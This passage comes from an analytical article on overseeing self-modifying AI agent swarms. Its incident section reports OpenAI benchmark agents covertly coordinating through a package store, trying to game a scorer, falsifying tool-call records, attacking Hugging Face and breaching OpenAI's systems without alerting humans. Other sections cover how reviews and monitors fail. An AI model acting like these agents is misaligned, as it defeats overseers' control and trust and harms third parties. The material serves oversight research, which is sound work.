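An inexpensive experiment could test whether the manifest helps overseers predict the effects of an edit. Before each run, some overseers would see the edit with its manifest, some only the edit, and some only each task's past results, which show which tasks are borderline. All would mark the tasks whose results they expected to change. If the overseers with the manifest did no better than those with only past results, the manifest would have given them an explanation without much understanding. For a swarm,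 overseers should also forecast changes in the division of work, such as how often the checker will take part.

### Leaning on the agent's own account

A manifest may even make a reviewer's judgement worse. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, raised this problem in a 2026 analysis of coding agents inside AI companies. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, agents submit their code with their own account of what they did and why. The researchers expect that reviewers who read this account, even sharp ones, will tend to go along with the stated intention, so the review is less independent than it looks.

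They also describe a slower version of the problem, in which code, tests and documentation written by agents accumulate and reviewers come to use them as the standard for what is normal. If the agents have a consistent blind spot, the tests they write will have it too. The same can happen in a self-modifying swarm. If the bridge swarm's agents write the constitution, the teammate profiles and the explanations of each edit, an overseer who checks an edit against the constitution is judging the agents' work by a standard the agents wrote.

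Warnings can also arrive after a company has already adopted its agents' code. According to OpenAI figures reported by Help Net Security, a model reviews about 99.9% of the traffic from the company's internal coding agents, with a delay of about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people get through roughly thirty summaries a week. If the bridge swarm finished a task every five minutes and made an edit after each one, it would have changed six times by the time a review with a 30-minute delay arrived.

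This was an analysis of how review could fail, not an experiment with reviewers. The researchers applied three methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI company, which they pieced together from public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They did not estimate how often reviewers are misled or by how much. One method assumes that things go wrong because people do their best under pressure, and the researchers acknowledge that this does not hold if an agent is gaming its controls.

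Still, the mechanism is plausible enough to justify an easy precaution. Reviewers can read the edit itself and write down what they expect it to do before they open the agent's explanation. They can then ask about any differences between the two accounts.

### A structure that nobody declared

The changes discussed so far all involved an edit that people could look at. Relationships between agents can also change through messages alone, which leaves nothing for a manifest to describe. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is an extreme and unusually well-documented case.

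OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

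Within days the group had leaders, a division of labour and rules, although nobody had designed it as a swarm or allowed it to reorganise itself. Much of the motive came from tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. Most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how this scorer worked.

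Wijk and colleagues reconstructed several of the roles agents took on. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. It made some agents recruiters, who were to find others with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group information. When the attack on Hugging Face began, different agents took the lead and the work split into specialised "lanes", so a chart of the group drawn on 10 July would have been out of date a day later.

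The group's rules governed shared resources. An agent could be the "owner" of a file or a line of work, post a HOLD to keep others away from it, or VETO another agent's plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate with a copy checked how a similar case had gone, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier step before going ahead.

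Some of these customs have a traceable history. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt, and this time others adopted it. One later mailbox collected 124 entries. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys for this purpose, but one agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

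Few agents dissented. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the board during the main phase of the attack joined it. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another continued but chose not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

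None of these objections reached a human. An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and Wijk and colleagues found none in which an agent did. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their task, some saw no way to do it, and some raised the matter on the message board instead. So the group had a working veto, but its overseers learned nothing from it. A swarm that is supposed to check itself needs a way for its agents to alert people outside it, and the agents need to know that they may use it.

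### What the overseers saw, and when

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's report.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents in training left one another notes in the package store and reached the internet | Around 26 May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
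| 26 June to 4 July | Agents in an evaluation took control of the store and shared results through it | On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an evaluation that used the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Heavy agent traffic put the store out of action | Responders found the break-in and took the store offline. The leaders of incident response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
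| 8 to 13 July | Agents built a new board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16 to 20 July | Agents gained further access inside OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own agents on 19 July and found the connection on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The board was first observed nearly eight weeks before the alert of 19 July.

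Missing records were only part of the difficulty. By 27 June, responders had received an alert and correctly traced it to agents using a package store as an improvised message board. Nobody seems to have predicted from this that agents would do the same again if they got the chance. That prediction would have given the on-call staff a reason to stop the run. An institution overseeing a swarm also has to get such explanations to the staff who need them, and this one did not reach them all.

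The response in early July also shows the limits of rollback. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the old messages. But within about two days of the restart, agents had a new board running and were using a different method to write on it. Erasing the messages had not removed the agents' tendency to look for such a channel. OpenAI later found that the model behind most of the activity had sometimes used improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. If so, the tendency was in the model's weights, and inspecting the store would not have revealed it.

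### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The investigation may be the closest thing available to a measure of how hard it is for people to understand a large group of agents. Three experienced researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million entries from the board. They spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. Their AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often left out the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues say they had to defer substantially to these analysts.

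The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but are not confident that they would have noticed. The counts of messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of motive. For example, the finding that 97 of 100 agents joined the attack partly to learn about the scorer comes from an automated classification that the investigators did not check in detail.

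They tested how complete their data were by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An overseer of any large swarm can copy this check, because it needs only a random sample and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

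METR had argued that an investigation of an incident like this should also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. If a swarm changes after every task, findings published months later would describe a version of it that no longer exists.

Much of the reconstruction relies on the agents' written reasoning, the text that a model produces before it acts, but this text can leave out what influenced the model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports an experiment in which Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not carry over to current ones.

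In the OpenAI incident, however, the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer. They tried to alter the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with full access would have seen that too. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they might have missed subtler cases. Where agents had falsified the log, their reasoning was a better guide to what had happened. An overseer should therefore compare the reasoning with the log and, where possible, keep a log of actions where the agents cannot reach it.

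Agents' frank reasoning is useful only if somebody reads it in time. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of earlier runs and found that cheating had increased during the training of the models involved. The written evidence already existed, but the company got better at finding such behaviour only in hindsight. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and faint reasoning about avoiding human detection, but this is weak evidence that the agents seldom considered deceiving humans because, as they point out, their scans could have missed stronger cases.

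### Comparing the declared structure with the observed one

Overseers can notice that a swarm's relationships have changed without reading every message, by comparing the links that the swarm's structure allows with the links that the agents used over some period. This comparison reveals undeclared links, which the agents used although the structure does not allow them, and allowed links that have fallen out of use.

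In the bridge swarm, D contains two links, chair–searcher and chair–checker. Suppose the logs for 50 tasks show that the chair exchanged messages with the searcher in all 50 and with the checker in one, and that in 12 tasks the checker opened a notes file that the searcher had written. O then contains all three possible links, and the comparison flags searcher–checker as undeclared. It doesn't flag chair–checker, because the chair used that link once, so the overseer also has to compare how often each link was used with how often it should have been. If every answer is supposed to pass through the checker, 49 contacts are missing. The same comparison would have exposed the bypassed answer check in Hwang and colleagues' GAIA swarm.

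The notes file shows why it is safer to draw a link whenever one agent reads what another has written, even if the text was not addressed to it. OpenAI's agents communicated through a store meant for software, so a map of the official message channels would have shown no contact between them.

For those agents D was empty, so a single message from one to another was enough to show, without a map, that something was wrong. The map helps with the next step, finding out who is directing whom. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 possible pairs. Wijk and colleagues counted 24,778 messages aimed at particular agents, so those messages connected at most 3.4% of the pairs. An overseer could start with the agents that sent the most assignments, then follow those assignments onward, as the investigators did with their sample of 30.

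Such a map has gaps. Agents on the board chose their own names, and anyone could post under any name, so the investigators traced messages back to transcripts. Some communication also happened off the board, for instance through files on outside services. The number of messages is also a poor measure of influence, since the agent that found working Hugging Face credentials changed the course of events with one post.

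### Conventions that leave no trace in the links

If every agent in a swarm is allowed to write to every other, no undeclared link can appear, but the agents may still settle into new habits. Two sets of experiments show how this can happen and how an overseer might detect it.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a naming game. The program repeatedly paired agents at random. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list, and both scored if the names matched. Agents remembered only their own recent rounds and knew nothing about the wider population, but populations still converged on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when agents tested alone showed no preference between them, so testing each agent alone would not have predicted what the group did. A small minority that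 stuck to a different name could eventually get the rest to adopt it.

The pairing was random throughout, so a map of who met whom would have looked the same before and after the convention formed. An overseer who plotted each name's share of the choices over time would have seen one name take over. For the bridge swarm, an overseer might plot the share of answers that rely on estimates, or the share of the chair's drafts that the checker sends back. The experimenters in the naming game knew which choice to watch, but in open-ended work an overseer has to guess where a convention might form.

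In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for coordination between agents that could not communicate. Each agent in a group guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl's method tests whether the agents' past guesses, taken together, predict what happens next better than each agent's guesses do separately. For example, if somebody wins a prize whenever two tossed coins match, seeing one coin doesn't help you predict whether they win, but seeing both lets you know for certain. Information theorists call information that exists only in the combination synergy.

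All the groups showed some synergy over time, but the agents' contributions fitted together poorly in groups with plain instructions. When Riedl gave each agent a persona, the agents developed stable differences in how they played. When the instructions also told them to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement one another. That addition would appear in a self-modifying swarm's record as a short edit to some instructions, with no sign that it changes how the agents relate to one another.

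The method depends on numerical moves and many rounds of the same game, and most swarms produce neither. It detects that agents are coordinating but doesn't identify what they have settled on. An overseer of a working swarm could use a signal like this to choose which traces to read in full.

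## Whether the agents can understand their own swarm

Overseers can study a swarm after the fact, but its members have to rely on what they know about it while they work. The chair of the bridge swarm can't divide up a question sensibly unless it knows which agents are available today and what they can do. If its information is out of date, it will send work to an agent that can no longer do it, and it may pass the same mistake on to the overseer.

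### What an agent would have to know

An agent needs to know who the other members are, what each can do, which rules apply now, and what has changed and why. The reasons for changes are easy to neglect because the swarm can run without them. Suppose the chair knows that the checker must approve every answer, but not that the swarm adopted this rule after some answers had presented estimates as official counts. When work is running slowly, the chair may propose dropping the rule, and agents that joined later may agree.

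A language model has general knowledge from training, but none about this particular swarm. In a modest and testable sense, an agent can therefore be said to "know" that the searcher flags estimates if that fact is in the text it receives or can look up, and it acts on the fact. Storing the fact is not enough. In Meta-Team, an agent sees only the name and a short description of each stored skill until it opens the full text, so a useful skill can remain in the files for a whole task without affecting it.

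### Knowledge spread over the group

Logicians write Kᵢp for "agent i knows that p is true". In a swarm of n agents, everybody knows p if

E p = K₁p and K₂p and … and Kₙp

The group has distributed knowledge of a fact if that fact follows from its members' combined knowledge. Suppose the searcher knows that one traffic count is an estimate, and the chair knows that the choice between two bridges depends on that count. Together these facts imply that the choice is uncertain, but neither agent knows this.

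Common knowledge is much stronger than everybody knowing:

C p = E p and E(E p) and E(E(E p)), and so on without end

Suppose a rule requires the searcher to write "est." after every estimate. The chair can then treat an unmarked figure as an official count, but only if it knows that the searcher has read the rule. If every agent has read the rule but doesn't know whether the others have, the chair still has to ask about every unmarked figure.

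No agent can work through endless levels of what agents know about each other's knowledge, but two or three levels are usually enough. A constitution that every agent receives, and that states that every agent receives it, provides all the levels at once, unlike private messages from the chair. This fails if some agents are still using an older version. Meta-Team avoids most of this problem by making its edits after a task has ended. A swarm that works on several tasks at once could put the constitution's version number on every message.

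### Where a swarm keeps its knowledge of itself

Meta-Team and AGORA store what agents know about their swarm in four kinds of record.

| Record | What it holds | Which agents read it |
|---|---|---|
| Roster | The agents available for a task | All |
| Constitution | Shared goals, principles for working together, decision rules | All |
| Teammate profile in Meta-Team | A teammate's reliability, strengths, weaknesses and style | The agent that wrote it |
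| Memo in AGORA | A teammate's strengths and weaknesses, advice on working with it, contradictions | All under collaboration; under conformity and competition, the chair reads every memo and the others only their own |

The records mostly describe the present. Patches to an agent's instructions partly show how that agent has changed, but the scaffold Hao and colleagues describe has no separate place to record how the roster and constitution have changed, or why. An agent that joins later learns the reason for a rule only if someone wrote it into the rule.

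Hwang and colleagues vary how much checking AGORA's memos get. Under collaboration, the agent writing a memo waits for a response from every teammate it worked with on the task before saving it. Competition requires the same review, and teammates can cite the agents' comparative scores in their objections. Under conformity, the agent saves the memo immediately and defers to what teammates report about themselves, so a teammate's mistaken view of its own abilities can go straight into the record. A separate model flags contradictions in memos but does not stop the memos from being saved.

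Notes on teammates seem useful, since Meta-Team's scores fell without them, but this doesn't show that the notes are true. A false note that the searcher is careless can still raise the score by making the chair check more figures. A single task is also poor evidence about a teammate. When Hwang and colleagues reran the same swarm on the same validation problems, about a third of the outcomes changed, so a memo written after one failure may mostly record bad luck.

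### After a new checker joins

Accurate notes become false when the agent they describe changes. Suppose the bridge swarm's checker used to catch 90% of faulty drafts, and the chair's profile of it reads "reliable; accept its verdict". The overseer then replaces it with an agent on a cheaper model that catches 60%. The roster still correctly lists a checker and the constitution still requires its approval, but the chair's profile is now wrong.

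If 30 of every 100 drafts contain a fault, the old checker let three of them through and the new one lets through twelve. Over the next 25 tasks, the chair should see about three failures instead of about one. But there is an 18% chance that it sees at most one and has no reason to be suspicious. Even three failures may not change its mind, because the word "reliable" contains no earlier count to compare them with.

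Some stale notes cause no failures. Suppose the swarm has opened a link between the searcher and the checker, and the searcher's note about the old checker reads "cannot open web pages; paste the whole source". The new checker can open pages, but the searcher keeps pasting long passages. This wastes time but causes no wrong answers that would prompt a correction.

A note that discourages contact can also prevent its own correction, because Meta-Team updates profiles only for pairs that exchanged messages during the task. If the chair's profile of the checker had read "slow; skip when time is short", the chair would keep skipping a new checker that is fast, so Meta-Team would update the profile less often.

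The replacement can inherit stale notes too. In Meta-Team, an agent is a folder of files, and a settings file names the model it runs on. If somebody changes only the model's name, the checker's role, patches and profiles stay in place. The new model then follows advice the old model wrote for itself, perhaps to compensate for weaknesses the new one doesn't have. In AGORA, memos also go to the models that write skills and memories for SkillOpt and MemRL, so a false statement about the old checker may survive in a skill document after the memo's author has corrected the memo.

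Swarms could avoid much of this by linking each profile to the version of the teammate it describes. When the teammate's model, tools or instructions change, the software would mark the notes as describing an earlier version. The swarm should also test the new member instead of waiting for failures. If the new checker catches only 12 of 20 planted faults, the chair can stop relying on the old note, because a checker that catches 90% of faults would catch so few less than once in a thousand such tests.

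### Finding the agent and the step at fault

To correct its understanding of itself, a swarm has to work out where a failure began. This is hard because an error can spread through later exchanges and hide its origin, as Qi and colleagues point out. Hao and colleagues tested three ways of tracing failures on TraceElephant, a benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). It contains 220 traces of failed tasks, each labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive step. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the label exactly.

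The traces have between 2 and 94 steps, with a median of 21, and involve two to four agents. Picking an agent at random would therefore be right between a quarter and half of the time, and picking a step at random would be right about 5% of the time on a trace of median length.

In the first method, one analyst read the whole trace and named the agent and step at fault in a single model call. In the second, a separate analyst read each agent's part and reported whether that agent had erred, at which step, and how confident it was. The method then selected the error reported with the most confidence. If no analyst reported an error, it selected the first step of the agent whose analyst was least confident that there was none.

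In the third method, each analyst also read only one agent's part, but posted a short summary of its findings, read the others' summaries and then went back over its own part. Each accusation received a weight of

w = c(1 + r)

where c is the analyst's confidence, from 0 to 1. The value of r is 1 if the analyst disagreed with the overall verdict and had evidence for this from its own part, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the analyst with the chair's part admits a fault with confidence 0.8, and the analyst with the searcher's part disputes the verdict with evidence and admits one with confidence 0.5. The weights are 0.8 and 1.0, so the searcher's step wins. This rule gives extra weight to dissent with evidence, but it still depends on how well the analysts judge their own confidence.

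Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the analysis. On the 106 traces of up to 128,000 tokens, the single analyst did better than the separate ones. On the 114 longer traces, the single analyst's accuracy dropped sharply, and it did worse than the separate analysts at naming both the agent and the step. This happened even though it had every trace in full, since the model could take in a million tokens. The analysts that exchanged findings were the most accurate in both groups.

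### Why the exchange may have won

The groups that exchanged findings did more work than the single analyst, which had one attempt at the trace. The groups wrote summaries, read them and checked their parts again. A fairer comparison would also let the single analyst reread the trace until it had used as many tokens as a group.

The exchanging analysts may also have had a head start. The rule for r refers to a "global verdict" that they can disagree with. If this was the single analyst's answer, they could see it and only needed to improve on it. The experiment would then show that discussion can correct a central analysis, but not that it can replace one.

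It is also unclear whether length causes the reversal at 128,000 tokens, because the long and short traces may come from different systems. Of the 220 traces, 85 come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task, and 91 from Magentic-One, which has fixed roles. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* describes as a single-agent scaffold. If all 44 were in the long group, they would make up 39% of it. *ReCast* (2026), a later study of fault-finding, uses only the Captain-Agent and Magentic-One traces, leaving out one that has no root-cause label. Repeating the comparison on those 175 traces, separately for each system, would show whether the reversal depends on length. Using more than two length groups would show where it occurs.

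An earlier benchmark, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), suggests that the best way to read a log also depends on the question. Models were best at naming the responsible agent when they read the whole log at once, and best at finding the decisive step when they read it step by step. An overseer deciding which agent to replace may need a different analysis from one deciding which instruction to fix.

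*CoLFA* (2026) describes a way other than discussion to shorten the reading. Its method uses the links between agents' work to choose which steps to read. On long multi-agent traces, its selection contained the decisive step 26.7% more often than an equally large selection of the most recent steps. The material for the analysis came to 40% of the full traces' tokens. A reader outside the swarm could use such a method without asking any agent for its account.

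In Hao and colleagues' own comparison of edits, the single analyst did better than the separate ones. The attribution experiment would lead us to expect the opposite, because the tasks in the edit comparison tend to produce long traces. Finding the decisive step and writing a useful edit may be different skills.

### Whether to rely on the agents' own explanations

The argument for asking the agents about a failure is that the evidence is scattered among them. Each agent has a part short enough to review, and by exchanging findings they can recover the connections between the parts. The attribution experiment supports dividing up the reading, but its analysts were new model calls that received other agents' recorded steps. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the original agents remember correctly or report truthfully.

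Memory may matter less than it would among people. An agent's memory of a task consists mainly of the text still in its context, where Meta-Team keeps at most 150 messages of the agent's history. During a long task, the early steps can drop out. The software also saves the trace, so the agent can reread those steps, but so can another model. If the trace is complete, an overseer who suspects the searcher can give the searcher's part of it to a new analyst and compare the analyst's account with the searcher's.

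Truthfulness is a more serious problem. In the Anthropic experiment with hidden hints, models often left out what had changed their answer, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their tool calls. Even without deception, an agent can preserve its own mistakes. *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (2026) warns about systems in which the same agent does a task, summarises the outcome and decides what to remember. If the searcher wrongly believes that a website publishes official counts, it may use the site, report success and record it as reliable. The paper proposes having several different agents build and verify such lessons together.

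Some self-reports are easier to check than others. In Meta-Team's book example, the web searcher admitted that a word count was an estimate, and anyone could confirm this from its search results. It would be much harder to confirm why the agent didn't say so at the time. Agents should therefore cite the steps that support their account, and overseers should treat statements about motives as suggestions about where to look.

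Several agents are also less of a safeguard if they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each of three agents misses 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault 2.7% of the time. But suppose none of them can recognise 20% of faults, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each agent still misses 30%, but all three miss the same fault about 20% of the time. Agents that run on the same model, as in Meta-Team's experiments, may be closer to the second case. Discussion can't help when no agent has noticed the fault, so at least one reviewer should run on a different model.

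A different problem is conformity, where an agent notices the fault but then gives way to the others. Hwang and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that conformity varies with the group's structure and the agents' roles. Pappu and colleagues' swarms averaged the expert's view with everybody else's, and in the naming game a committed minority could change the whole population's choice. None of this work was about explaining failures, but it gives good reason to expect that an agent with the correct explanation will sometimes abandon it.

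Overseers can measure how discussion changes the agents' explanations by having each agent write down its own before it sees the others'. Suppose the agents together name the right step for 24 of 40 planted faults before a discussion and for 28 afterwards. The discussion may have corrected ten wrong explanations and spoiled six right ones, for a net gain of four. In the attribution experiment, the analysts each committed to a summary before they read the others'. In Meta-Team's ordinary cycle, all the agents receive the same diagnosis of the error before they reflect, so a wrong diagnosis may mislead them all.

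### One account for agents and people

Ideally, agents and overseers would read the same account of the swarm. Meta-Team comes fairly close because its profiles, patches and constitution are plain text. Its rule on looked-up values is clear to both people and agents, although they may disagree about which calculations are important enough for a second check.

Other records help agents but give people little information. In MemRL, a person can read every memory in a role's bank and still not know which five or fewer the role will retrieve for the next task. Agents might also develop a shorthand. The bridge swarm's searcher could write "1-way: x2; est: 2nd src" to remind itself to double counts that cover only one direction and to find a second source for estimates. Another agent on the same model might understand this perfectly while an overseer can only guess. A replacement on a different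 model might have to guess too, so readable notes also help the swarm keep what it has learned.

The opposite problem is a summary that people find clear but agents can't act on. "The team now takes more care with its sources" would look good in a weekly report, but it doesn't tell the searcher what to do differently. A vague summary from the searcher can also mislead Meta-Team's chair, just as it would mislead a person, because the chair decides on the roster and the constitution from short summaries and suggestions, without rereading the whole trace.

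If agents and people do need different versions, an overseer can test whether the versions agree by giving one copy of the swarm the original note, another copy the summary written for people, and both the same questions. If the agents flag estimates in 95 of 100 answers with the note but in only 60 with the summary, the summary has left out something they were using. People should also be tested on how well they can predict the swarm's behaviour from each version, because a summary can contain every instruction the agents need and still be too long or too technical for the person who has to approve it.

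## What it means for a swarm to improve

An overseer and the agents can agree on what an edit does to the bridge swarm and still disagree about whether it makes the swarm better. If a second searcher makes the answers more accurate but three times as expensive, whether the swarm has improved depends on who pays for the answers and what they use them for.

### Better at what, and at what price

Improvement is a relation between two versions of a swarm. It holds only for a given set of tasks, a given budget and a given list of things that must not get worse. In symbols, M′ improves on M if

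U(M′; T, B) > U(M; T, B), and gⱼ(M′) ≥ gⱼ(M) for every j

U is the average score on the tasks T, weighted by how often each kind of task comes up, when the swarm may spend at most B on each task. The measures gⱼ cover whatever the overseer won't sacrifice for a higher score, such as the share of answers that go through the checker. Higher values of each gⱼ are better.

Suppose a second searcher joins the bridge swarm, and the chair now uses a figure only if both searchers agree on it. The overseer tests the old and new versions on 100 questions, 60 about bridges with official traffic counts and 40 about bridges without. Correct answers fall from 54 to 51 on the questions with official counts, because the new searcher sometimes finds an outdated count and the chair can't tell which figure is right. They rise from 16 to 27 on the questions without official counts. Token use rises from 20,000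 to 60,000 per question.

| Tasks, budget and conditions | Old version | New version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 questions, no token limit | 70% correct | 78% correct | Improvement |
| Only one question in ten lacks official counts, no token limit | 85% correct | 83% correct | Decline |
| The 100 questions, at most 30,000 tokens each | 70% correct | 35% correct | Decline |
| The 100 questions, no token limit, and no more wrong answers without a warning | 12 such answers | 17 such answers | No improvement |

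In the last row, both searchers sometimes copy a figure from the same website. The chair treats their agreement as confirmation and leaves out the warning it used to give.

These verdicts are consistent because each concerns a different question. In the last row, neither version improves on the other, since the old one scores lower and the new one misleads more often. An overseer who chooses the tasks, budget and conditions after seeing the results can usually find a combination that favours the edit, so writing them down beforehand is safer.

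### Five claims that need different evidence

A claim that a swarm has improved may mean that it scores higher, costs less, does better on new tasks, works better as a group, or has become better at improving itself. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

In *HarnessX*, the evolved scaffold used about 25% fewer tokens per task on GAIA but about 60% more on ALFWorld. The ALFWorld score of the agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 83.6% to 94.8%, but tokens per solved task also rose by about 41%. Evolving the scaffold takes tokens too. One evolution run on GAIA used 107.8 million tokens and saved about 83,000 on each later task, so it would take about 1,300 tasks to recover the tokens used, assuming the scaffold then stays fixed. A swarm that continues to edit itself uses more tokens for each round of edits.

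*HarnessX* measures all its gains on the same tasks that guided the edits, so they don't show how the agents would do on new ones. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a single coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4% on the 500 software repairs used to select its edits. It rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, or about eleven more repairs, on 207 repairs not used in the selection. Both new scores are about 15% higher than the old ones, so most of the gain seems to have carried over.

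To find out whether a swarm works better as a group, an overseer can apply each edit separately. Suppose the bridge swarm gets a searcher with a stronger model and a direct link between the searcher and the checker, and its score rises from 70 to 82. With only the new searcher it scores 77, a gain of seven points, and with only the new link it scores 71, a gain of one. The other four points appear only when the swarm has both, perhaps because the new searcher explains its sources well enough for the checker to use them. If the new searcher scores 84 when it works alone, the swarm has improved but still scores lower than its best member.

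### Judging a version by its descendants

The ability to improve later is the hardest of the five to measure, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of the coding agents it has produced, selects one, has it modify its own code, and scores the new version on programming tasks. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) treats this score as a sign of the ability to improve further, on the grounds that rewriting one's own code is a programming task.

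*Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the system, identifies a weakness in this reasoning. In the original system, a fixed, hand-written procedure generates the instructions for each modification, so repeated self-improvement depends on how closely skill at programming matches skill at self-modification. The extended system lets the agent rewrite that procedure too. There is even less reason to expect such a match in the bridge swarm, because agents good at finding traffic counts may be poor at rewriting one another's instructions.

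Wang and colleagues judge a version by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. They define the clade metaproductivity of a version a as

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

where a′ ranges over a and all the descendants it will have when the search ends. It is the score that the best member of the family can be expected to reach. Since nobody knows this in advance, the search estimates it by dividing the number of tests that the whole clade has passed by the number it has taken.

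Suppose version A passed 30 of 50 tests, and its two children passed 20 and 22 of 50. Together, these results give A an estimate of 72 out of 150, or 48%. Version B passed 25 of 50, but its children passed 30 and 32, so its estimate is 87 out of 150, or 58%. This search would favour B, whereas a search guided by each version's own score would build on A. This search chooses partly at random, so versions with few tests can still be chosen.

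Wang and colleagues checked the estimates against the best score that any descendant of each version had reached. They left the tests of that descendant's branch out of the estimate, so that its results were not used to predict its own score. The correlation was 0.78 on a set of 60 software repairs and 0.63 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. For the score-based guides used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, another self-improving coding agent, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44. These figures give more weight to versions with more tests. Without the weighting, the new measure's correlation on the 60 repairs was 0.51, slightly higher than the 0.41 and 0.44 for the two score-based guides.

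The search may also have raised the correlation. A version with a promising clade gets more children, and the best of many children tends to score higher than the best of a few.

It is less clear that the measure leads to better agents. All three systems started from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 repairs. After up to 800 tests, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 and the best from the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32. SICA's best agent solved 30, but its run had repeated errors partway through. A lead of two repairs is too small to be strong evidence that the measure helps. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of allocated processor time, compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, but it also ran edits and tests in parallel, so better scheduling may explain as much of the saving as the measure does.

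The measure also mixes a version's ability to improve with the performance it passes on to its descendants. If version A scores 70 and all its descendants score 70, it has a higher CMP than version B, which scores 50 and has a best descendant at 65, though only B's descendants improved on it. This makes sense for a search that only needs the best final agent, as Wang and colleagues assume in their theoretical argument. When a swarm is in daily use, the scores of earlier versions matter too, because people rely on their answers.

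To judge whether a swarm has become better at improving itself, an overseer should look at how much its descendants gain, while accounting for their starting scores, since it is easier to gain ten points from 50 than from 85. A fairer test would have the earlier and later versions of the swarm each edit copies of the same third swarm, with the same practice tasks and number of edits, and compare how much the copies gain over several evolution runs.

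### When the yardstick moves

A score is hard to interpret if the test changes along with the swarm, as happens whenever agents score one another. Suppose the bridge swarm's checker approved 70% of drafts in March and approves 90% in May. The drafts may have improved, or the checker may have become more lenient. An overseer who kept the March drafts and the March checker can check for both by running each checker on both sets of drafts.

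| | Drafts from March | Drafts from May |
|---|---|---|
| March checker approves | 70% | 72% |
| May checker approves | 88% | 90% |

Each checker approves the May drafts only slightly more often than the March drafts, so nearly all of the rise comes from the change of checker. The overseer would still need drafts with known faults to find out whether the March checker was too strict or the May checker is too lenient.

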